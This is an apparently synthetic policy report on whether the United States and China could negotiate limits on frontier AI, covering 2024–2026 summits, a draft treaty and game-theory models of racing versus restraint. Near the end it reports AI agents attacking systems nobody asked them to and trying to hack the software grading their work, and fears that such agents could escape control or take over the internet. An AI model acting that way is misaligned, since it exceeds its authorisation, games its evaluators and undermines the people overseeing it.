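# Preconditions for international negotiation on AI, and whether talks entrench technology blocs

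## What states would negotiate about, and what counts as a precondition

Diplomats took up artificial intelligence because the most capable systems, known as frontier models, carry risks that cross borders. Criminals or hostile states could use a model to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon. Commanders could misread a rival's automated systems in a crisis, and some researchers fear that later models will escape human control. The United States and China build most frontier models, with Chinese companies some months behind American ones. Officials from the two countries have talked about AI on and off since 2024. No group of states has yet accepted binding limits on how far or how fast it develops the technology.

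### Four kinds of contact

Treaties are only one way for rival governments to deal with each other over AI, and the most demanding one.

The least demanding option is parallel national action, in which each government makes its own country's AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". One example is China's rules on registering and testing models, which its regulators have built up over four years. The approach requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. Sheehan would still have the two governments share information, provided that it adds far more safety than capability, so a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. The drawback is that neither government gains any leverage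 over the other, and Sheehan acknowledges that the approach may not be enough.

A dialogue is a set of official talks in which governments exchange information and views without bargaining over commitments. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping set one up in September 2026, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It required so little prior agreement that the parties did not even have to settle its name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described its content as exchanges on testing advanced models before release and communication about serious incidents. According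 to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it includes no commitment to slow development.

Confidence-building measures go a step further. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines them as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, so that an accident is less likely to turn into a conflict. The same summit produced one, a channel for handling AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported it together with a plan to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel needs an office at each end and some shared idea of what counts as an incident, but it does not require trust. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the two governments working towards it amid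 accusations of AI theft. Lonergan is clear that none of this amounts to arms control, since the channel does not restrict anyone's research and has no means of verification or enforcement.

A limits agreement, by contrast, is a negotiated commitment to restrict the development or use of AI. The closest example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles of a possible treaty. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government that pauses therefore has to know that its rival has paused too, and be able to react if it has not. That is a lot to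 require in advance, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist.

They also sketch a hypothetical path from the easy steps to the hard one. It starts with joint declarations and chip tracking, then adds secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then moves to negotiated limits. Sheehan treats a binding deal as a bonus, and on that view an incident channel is worth having even if nothing follows from it.

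### What an agreement could limit

Negotiators could try to restrict computing power, training runs, or the capabilities, release or military use of models. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers several of these. It is meant to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), for decades if necessary, while people keep using today's systems.

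The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. It measures hardware in units of the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

| Activity | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Leave it alone |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Require advance notice, approved methods, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
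| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban it |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Ban it |
| Linked or co-located chips worth more than 16 H100s | Require the owner to keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

The proposed training ceiling is severe. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a cap below what states already have. The chip rule supports the training rule by making banned runs impractical for owners with too few chips to be monitored. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

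Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, since that is what worries people. They settle for limiting computation because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Better algorithms weaken such a limit. On the estimate they use, the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third every year. If that continued, a training run at the 10²⁴ ceiling after three years would match one that had once taken 10²⁴ × 3³, or 2.7 × 10²⁵, operations. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. This ban is its most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on training computation alone and accepts that models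 would keep improving under it. That would be a pacing agreement, one that slows the frontier without stopping it.

Limits on release would let developers train a model but not publish or sell it until it had passed certain tests. Such limits come too late for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their ceiling as of mid-2025. The weights of many are already public, so the draft restricts only heavy retraining of these models.

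Military use is the only subject on which Trump and Xi have reportedly reached an understanding. Bessent said in November 2026 that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States and China had already made a statement in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are easy to make, because they don't change either side's capabilities and an outsider would struggle to check whether an officer really weighs a machine's recommendation.

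Whatever the agreement limits, the parties have to decide who runs it and how it ends. Under the draft, an Executive Council of the United States and China would decide by consensus. Inspecting a suspected site would need both votes, so either government could block an inspection on its own soil, and each would have to rely on its intelligence services instead. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, with military strikes on data centres as a last resort. A state that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement they cannot leave, and proposes four months' notice instead. That is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could stay ahead of an outsider who was catching up. Finke also surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental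 treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

### Technology stacks and technology blocs

An AI system depends on a stack of technologies: chips and the machines that make them at the bottom, then data centres, models, technical standards and, at the top, the applications people use. Limits on computing power act on the bottom of this stack. The lower layers have few suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines this work requires. Because the supply chain is so narrow, chips are convenient both to monitor and to withhold, and the United States does withhold them through export controls, which restrict sales abroad. China has an emerging chip industry of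 its own, though, and models are far easier to move than hardware.

A technology bloc is a group of states that build on one technology stack and face pressure not to use its rival. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls on the Communist states through a committee called CoCom, whose lists included semiconductors. Today the United States leads a supply-chain grouping called Pax Silica, and China promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Asia Times reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, in July 2026, and that Chinese commentators expect further American curbs to push Chinese firms into building their own ecosystem. A partnership is weaker than a bloc, since a country can sign one and still buy American chips. Under the draft agreement, members could buy chips under monitoring, while outsiders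 would normally get none. Because the United States and China would both be members, the division would be between members and outsiders instead of between an American and a Chinese bloc.

### Three senses of "precondition"

The word "precondition" covers three things in this debate. A starting condition must be met before governments will negotiate at all. Bessent gave an example when he told CNBC that the two countries would probably not be talking about AI at all if the Chinese were ahead, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. A success condition must be met for talks to produce an agreement that holds. Verification is the one usually proposed, and Scher and colleagues build their draft around it because the parties do not trust each other. A bargaining demand is something one government insists on because it wants it.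 Sheehan warns against a deal based on such a demand, in which China would do more on safety if the United States loosened its chip controls, and advises Washington to walk away if that is all Chinese officials are interested in.

Mistaking a condition for success for a condition for starting leads to bad advice, because it means waiting for something that only negotiation can supply. The United States and the Soviet Union opened strategic arms talks in 1969 and signed a first treaty in 1972. The later START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and negotiators worked out the exchange of site data and the inspections during those talks. If verification falls short, negotiators can also narrow the treaty's scope, as they did in the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

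The dialogue of September 2026 is good evidence that the two governments will meet despite their mistrust. Neither had to give anything up, though, so it is very weak evidence about whether they would agree to limits.

Bargaining demands are harder to identify, because a government has good reason to present what it wants as a need. When Bessent proposed the incident alerts that month, the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Within a week the two governments had announced the channel, so looser chip controls were evidently not a starting condition for it. They might still be a success condition for an agreement on limits, since a country that is behind could lock in its own chip shortage by agreeing to a freeze.

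One round of talks held without a supposed starting condition refutes it. Refuting a success condition takes an agreement that lasted without it, and because there are no such agreements on AI, the evidence has to come from nuclear and naval ones. Bessent's claim is hard to test because the United States has led throughout, so there is no period without a US lead for comparison. One success condition can also substitute for another. Finke argues that governments that feared nuclear war accepted inspections they would otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive, and that a strong enough belief in the dangers of AI would likewise make governments less protective of their sovereignty.

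A limits agreement could have six preconditions, in some sense of the word. Both governments may have to prefer shared limits to an open race. Their capabilities may have to be close enough that a limit does not simply preserve one side's advantage. Each may have to recognise, whether in fact, in status or in law, that the other has a capability of its own. They may need a way to verify that each is keeping the agreement. They may have to settle an agenda, including whether it covers chips. Finally, each may have to be able to bind its own companies, armed forces and future leaders to the agreement.

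## How the United States and China came to hold AI talks, 2024 to 2026

The diplomatic record since 2024 is a first check on that list. It consists of a meeting in Geneva, a joint statement by the two presidents, trade talks at which AI came up, and three summits.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

The first meeting between the two governments devoted to AI risk took place in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched, as Washington sent mainly technical experts and Beijing mainly diplomats, who used the session to object to American controls on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser at the time of the talks, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting "didn't produce any significant results", although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

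China took part in the Geneva talks despite US chip controls, complained about them there and won no concession. Looser controls were therefore a bargaining demand at that point, not a precondition for talks. No second session followed for more than two years. The unanswered complaint may have made Chinese officials less keen on one, but that is a guess.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan calls this their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI, and says it took more than a year to negotiate. The principle was easy to accept, because almost nobody wants to hand nuclear decisions to software, but according to Sullivan, Chinese officials are sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies,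 so by agreeing to it Beijing would visibly distance itself somewhat from Moscow.

Sullivan helped run this policy and has a reason to present a small result as hard-won. Still, his explanation is specific, and it includes an obstacle that none of the six preconditions covers. China's relationship with a third country helped delay a promise that required neither side to give up any capability. Negotiators seeking a real limit would probably meet more such obstacles.

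*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear statement. This is doubtful because, if the negotiation lasted more than a year, it had begun by mid-November 2023, six months before the Geneva meeting.

### The two-year gap

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, though people on both sides remained interested in one. Academics and business leaders kept meeting unofficially, and in January 2026 Sullivan called for sustained senior-level diplomacy. That month, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos for the official dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

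Parity, verification and a deal on chips can't explain why the talks stopped or why they started again, because all three were missing both when the governments talked and when they did not. The United States was ahead in 2024 and still ahead in 2026. Neither government could verify the other's conduct at either date, and the chip controls remained in force throughout.

Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, and Trump and Xi planned an unusual number of meetings for 2026. AI models had also become more alarming. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. With only one gap to study, we cannot separate the effect of the new president from that of the new models.

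### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue. The ministry gave no agenda. The only details came from Bessent, who ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He said the talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable, and the first talks took place about eighteen weeks after the summit.

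The American aim of keeping models away from terrorists and criminals required little of either country, since neither would have to hold back its own development. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a wider agenda, saying that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

Chinese academics were more specific, although they were not speaking for their government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University dismissed a sweeping framework as "unrealistic" and recommended narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later, the two governments agreed to the second of these. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment or compliance schemes that the United States had designed alone. Of all the Chinese commentary,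 this comes closest to a condition for starting talks. It concerns China's standing in the talks, and a country could insist on it whether its models were ahead or behind.

The American and Chinese accounts of the summit share the phrase "strategic stability" but differ on its meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it describes a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and concluded that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. China's formal announcement on AI did not give the purpose of the talks, and the American purpose is known from Bessent's remarks.

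Little came of it over the summer. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), published just before the next summit, reported that the two countries had signed no document on AI and that none of the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China had moved.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Officials finally talked on Sunday 20 September, in JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The meeting was for economic and trade consultations, but they also discussed AI.

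The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, although news reports called this their first AI dialogue. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (秦, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry's spokesman, who made the narrower claim that it was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. The AI talks probably started more easily because they were part of an existing negotiation between teams used to dealing with each other. Such a mechanism can't be a precondition for talks, though, because the Geneva delegations met without one.

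The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent's argument that this would make the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" less opaque to each other. Bessent thus acknowledged that China has a major capability of its own, while ranking it second. China also wanted looser chip controls, which were among Xi's main requests that week, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

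Trump's public position was hard to reconcile with Bessent's proposal. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he posted that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and said that China held the same position. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi stopped well short of calling for binding limits, but he did not defend leaving things alone either.

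The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had addressed the UN Security Council the day before. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems for countries to check one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. The United States and China went straight to a two-country version of the alert system, which includes nothing that inspectors could check.

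The state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the results. The seventh item, on AI, includes both the dialogue and the incident channel, as does the American fact sheet. The plan for military crisis communications appears after the numbered list.

The two governments' versions differ in smaller ways:

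- **The name.** According to the White House, the two sides agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported. The Chinese list has no such agreement.
- **The date.** The Chinese text schedules the next exchange "in November 2026", and the American one "by November 2026".
- **Human control.** Lonergan quotes a line that AI "must be kept under human control", and another about jointly preventing its misuse, from the Chinese readout alone.

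Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese team seems to have considered this unfinished. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. It proposed that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report and how quickly. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report. Such a rule would turn a voluntary confidence-building measure into an obligation, and enforcing it would require a way to detect unreported incidents.

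CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more doubtful in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Kreps argued that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

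### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and reports that the presidents discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Guardrails that the two countries set for themselves would be compatible with that position, but nobody has explained what the agreed guardrails are.

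Bessent made a more concrete claim the next day, in the interview about human involvement in military decisions. The wording AsiaOne quotes is looser than the headline. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of AI not being autonomous for "major military actions", and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would violate the first version but might well comply with the other two.

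Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the guardrails or the military understanding. It mentions AI once, when Xi alone calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It records joint decisions on other matters, including an action plan for the wider relationship, so it could have included a joint decision on AI. No written statement that either government released after the talks mentions the military understanding.

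Xi may well have agreed to it in conversation. But without a text, neither government can hold the other to a particular version, and Chinese officials have not publicly committed to any of Bessent's three versions. The 2024 nuclear statement was much narrower but had fixed wording. Before the Beijing summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested building on that statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. The agreement Bessent described extends the subject from nuclear weapons to military action in general and leaves the details to be worked out later, if at all.

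It is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covered a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, gave its location as Shenzhen. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, and noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The presidents then discussed AI on 19 November. Officials may have counted that as the exchange, or held a separate session around the same time. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's later remarks, reported by AsiaOne, mentions a meeting of the dialogue or a working channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

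### Conditions in place at each round

The chip dispute was no closer to a settlement in November 2026 than at the Geneva talks. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, but Xi still met Trump. A dialogue or a simple confidence-building measure therefore does not first require parity, verification or a deal on chips.

They could still be conditions for successfully negotiating limits on AI development. These rounds don't show whether they are, because there is no public sign that either government proposed such a limit at any of them. The nuclear statement and the reported military understanding concern how armed forces use AI, and don't restrict what companies build. For the same reason, the rounds never tested whether either government could bind its own companies and successors. Trump's public statements suggest that he doesn't want limits.

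In the table, "implicit" recognition means that Washington dealt with China as a counterpart on AI, which is weaker than formally acknowledging China's capability.

| Round | Result on AI | Parity | Recognition of China's capability | Verification | Chip dispute settled | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | No | Implicit | No | No | No |
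| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | No | Implicit | No | No | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Promise of a dialogue | No | Implicit | No | No | No |
| New York, September 2026 | First talks; US proposal for incident alerts | No | Spoken, as "No. 2" | No | No | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | No | Implicit | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unspecified guardrails; unwritten military understanding | No | Implicit | No | No | No |

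## When a government gains more from limits than from racing

A government will sign an agreement to limit AI only if it expects to do better under it than in an open race. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Whether that interest exists depends on how much each government wants to win, how good it thinks its chances are, and how likely it thinks the race is to end in disaster for everyone.

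### A simple model of the choice

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, put these judgements into a formula. The guarantees are a proposed security processor on each AI chip, which would let outsiders check how the owner uses the chip or would block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie wanted to know whether an agreement built on such chips would last. They imagine two rival powers that each choose between keeping the agreement and secretly breaking it. Once one catches the other cheating, both abandon the agreement and race. The model has four terms:

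- **U(C)** is the value of cooperating, with both sides keeping the agreement and the present balance of power intact. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, through loss of control over AI, war or misuse.
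- **P(W | D)** is the probability that a government wins the race if it is the first to defect from the agreement.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The expected value of defecting is therefore U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), and a government gains more by cooperating whenever that product is below 1.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to put U(W) at 1.5 at most and P(doom) at 0.1 at least. The 1.5 is a compromise between a state that values every extra piece of territory and resources equally, which would put U(W) between 2 and 10, and one content with what it has, which would put it near 1. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the average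 future, and because the respondents probably left out lesser disasters such as a great-power war. With these values, a government keeps the agreement unless cheating would give it more than a 74 percent chance of winning.

Joining an agreement is much the same decision, except that the leader starts with better odds. Aarne and Petrie find that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning may still gain from joining, given plausible values for the other terms. The result depends heavily on those values. With their sample figures, the leader would refuse because 80 percent is above the 74 percent threshold.

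Suppose, for illustration, that U(C) is 1 and U(W) is 1.5, and that the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and the follower 20 percent.

| P(doom) | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the follower | What the leader should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24 | Join |
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 | 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 | Race |

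The leader's answer flips when P(doom) is about 17 percent. Two advisers who agreed on everything else could give a president opposite advice because one put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and the other at 20, and nobody can measure that risk. If P(doom) were above a third, even a government certain to win would do better to cooperate. (Aarne and Petrie print this last condition as P(doom) > 1 / U(W), apparently a slip, since their inequality gives 1 − 1 / U(W).)

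The follower gains from an agreement in both rows. Even with no risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth only 0.3 to it. It can therefore offer the leader concessions in return for signing, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. In the second row, the leader needs only a little over 0.08 more than an equal agreement provides.

This assumes that an agreement is worth as much to the follower as to the leader. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If Chinese leaders valued permanent second place at 0.2, they would prefer a race worth 0.24. The leading country could offer better terms or make the race less attractive. Salib favours pressure, and wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

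The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth more than 0.25, the leader in the first row of the table should race after all.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Even if both governments would gain from limits, they may not get them. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the other will help does better to hunt a rabbit. Similarly, a government that wants limits will still race if it expects its rival to race.

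RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this structure if the payoffs meet certain conditions. Dasdan also rates governing transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, using an admittedly heuristic index. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude instead that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

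Aarne and Petrie's formula helps explain how people can disagree so sharply. If two equally capable powers both put U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10 percent, an open race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.675, to each, so both prefer limits. But if secret cheating would raise a government's chance of winning to 80 percent, cheating is worth 1.08, more than keeping to the limits, and the powers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each could detect cheating quickly enough to keep the odds near even, they would be in a stag hunt instead. Verification can therefore protect the gains both powers would get from limits, but it can't do much to change the mind of a government that would rather race openly.

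### Whether it takes a crisis

A government's estimate of what it gains from limits depends on its beliefs, which events can change. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 to make the threat of nuclear conflict clear. Weisiger is writing about nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning applies to AI. Governments weigh the shared benefits of a deal against their wish for the best possible terms, and they haggle less when they fear what would happen without one.

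Negotiations between the nuclear powers moved faster after the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis did not start them, so the history supports a weaker claim than people usually draw from it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating over a nuclear test ban since 1958. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and in August the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

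In the same year, they failed to agree on a more ambitious ban on all tests. It would have needed on-site inspections, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two governments also disagreed over procedures and treaty language. They could not settle these differences even though they had come close to nuclear war a few months earlier. They went on testing underground, and they did not sign limits on their missiles until 1972.

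Weisiger also doubts that another scare would have the same effect. In 1983 Soviet officials feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for an attack, but it is not obvious that this made either side more willing to negotiate. A government can even learn from a crisis that brinkmanship works.

Events in 2026 partly tested this idea for AI. On 7 April Anthropic, a leading American AI company, disclosed the capabilities of its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Banks and other companies hurried to repair their systems.

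*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites officials who said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions, before the May summit in Beijing, about reviving talks on an emergency channel. In it, Sullivan recalls urging the incoming Trump team to continue the Biden-era dialogue and finding little interest. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he added. Sullivan worked for the rival administration, but the timing supports him. Trump had been president for well over a year when the policy changed, so the new models are a better explanation for the return to talks than the change of president.

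Fear of Mythos did not make the governments ready for limits. A week before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the model's release called for a dialogue, which should build a common understanding before anyone tried to negotiate specific outcomes. In June, Ferguson (2026) still saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. With its toughest measure that month, Washington restricted a model it found alarming without needing anything from China. Dodge and Hochberg recount in the journal version of their article that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled goods, reportedly after Amazon researchers had got round the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic withdrew Mythos and a related model, Fable, from public release.

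Over the summer, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the software grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

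Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, gives a second reason for slowing down: AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He would let training continue but place independent evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democracies agree on common limits, and finally coordinate with authoritarian governments. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay within nine hours.

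Neither government was persuaded to follow them. Trump posted two days later that "We are leading China, and all others". China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei had made that reaction more likely by also asking Washington to keep its chip restrictions on China. No Chinese laboratory is known to have made a similar appeal, but Chinese experts had expressed alarm about Mythos in May, so Berkowitz went a little too far in thinking that nobody in China was having the same change of heart.

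These fears put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel. Governments evidently don't need a disaster to start talking about AI, but they may still need one, or something close to it, before they accept limits.

An alarming event can make winning look more valuable as well as more dangerous. Mythos showed that AI could threaten everyone's computers, but also that whoever had the best model would have a formidable weapon. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a demonstration doubles the leader's estimate of P(doom) from 10 to 20 percent and raises U(W) from 1.5 to 1.7. Racing is then worth 1.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1.09, slightly more than the 1.08 before. Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*,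 considered a pause out of the question for much the same reason, since Trump believes that "whoever wins AI, wins".

An accident in which AI escapes its developers' control has no such upside. By this logic the Hugging Face incident was a better argument for limits than Mythos, although Mythos seems to have done more to bring the governments together.

### The case that no shared gain exists

Dodge and Hochberg deny that the United States and China could both benefit from an agreement. In their view, the two countries want incompatible world orders and see AI as a way to get them. China would join only if its leaders believed the agreement gave them a comparative advantage.

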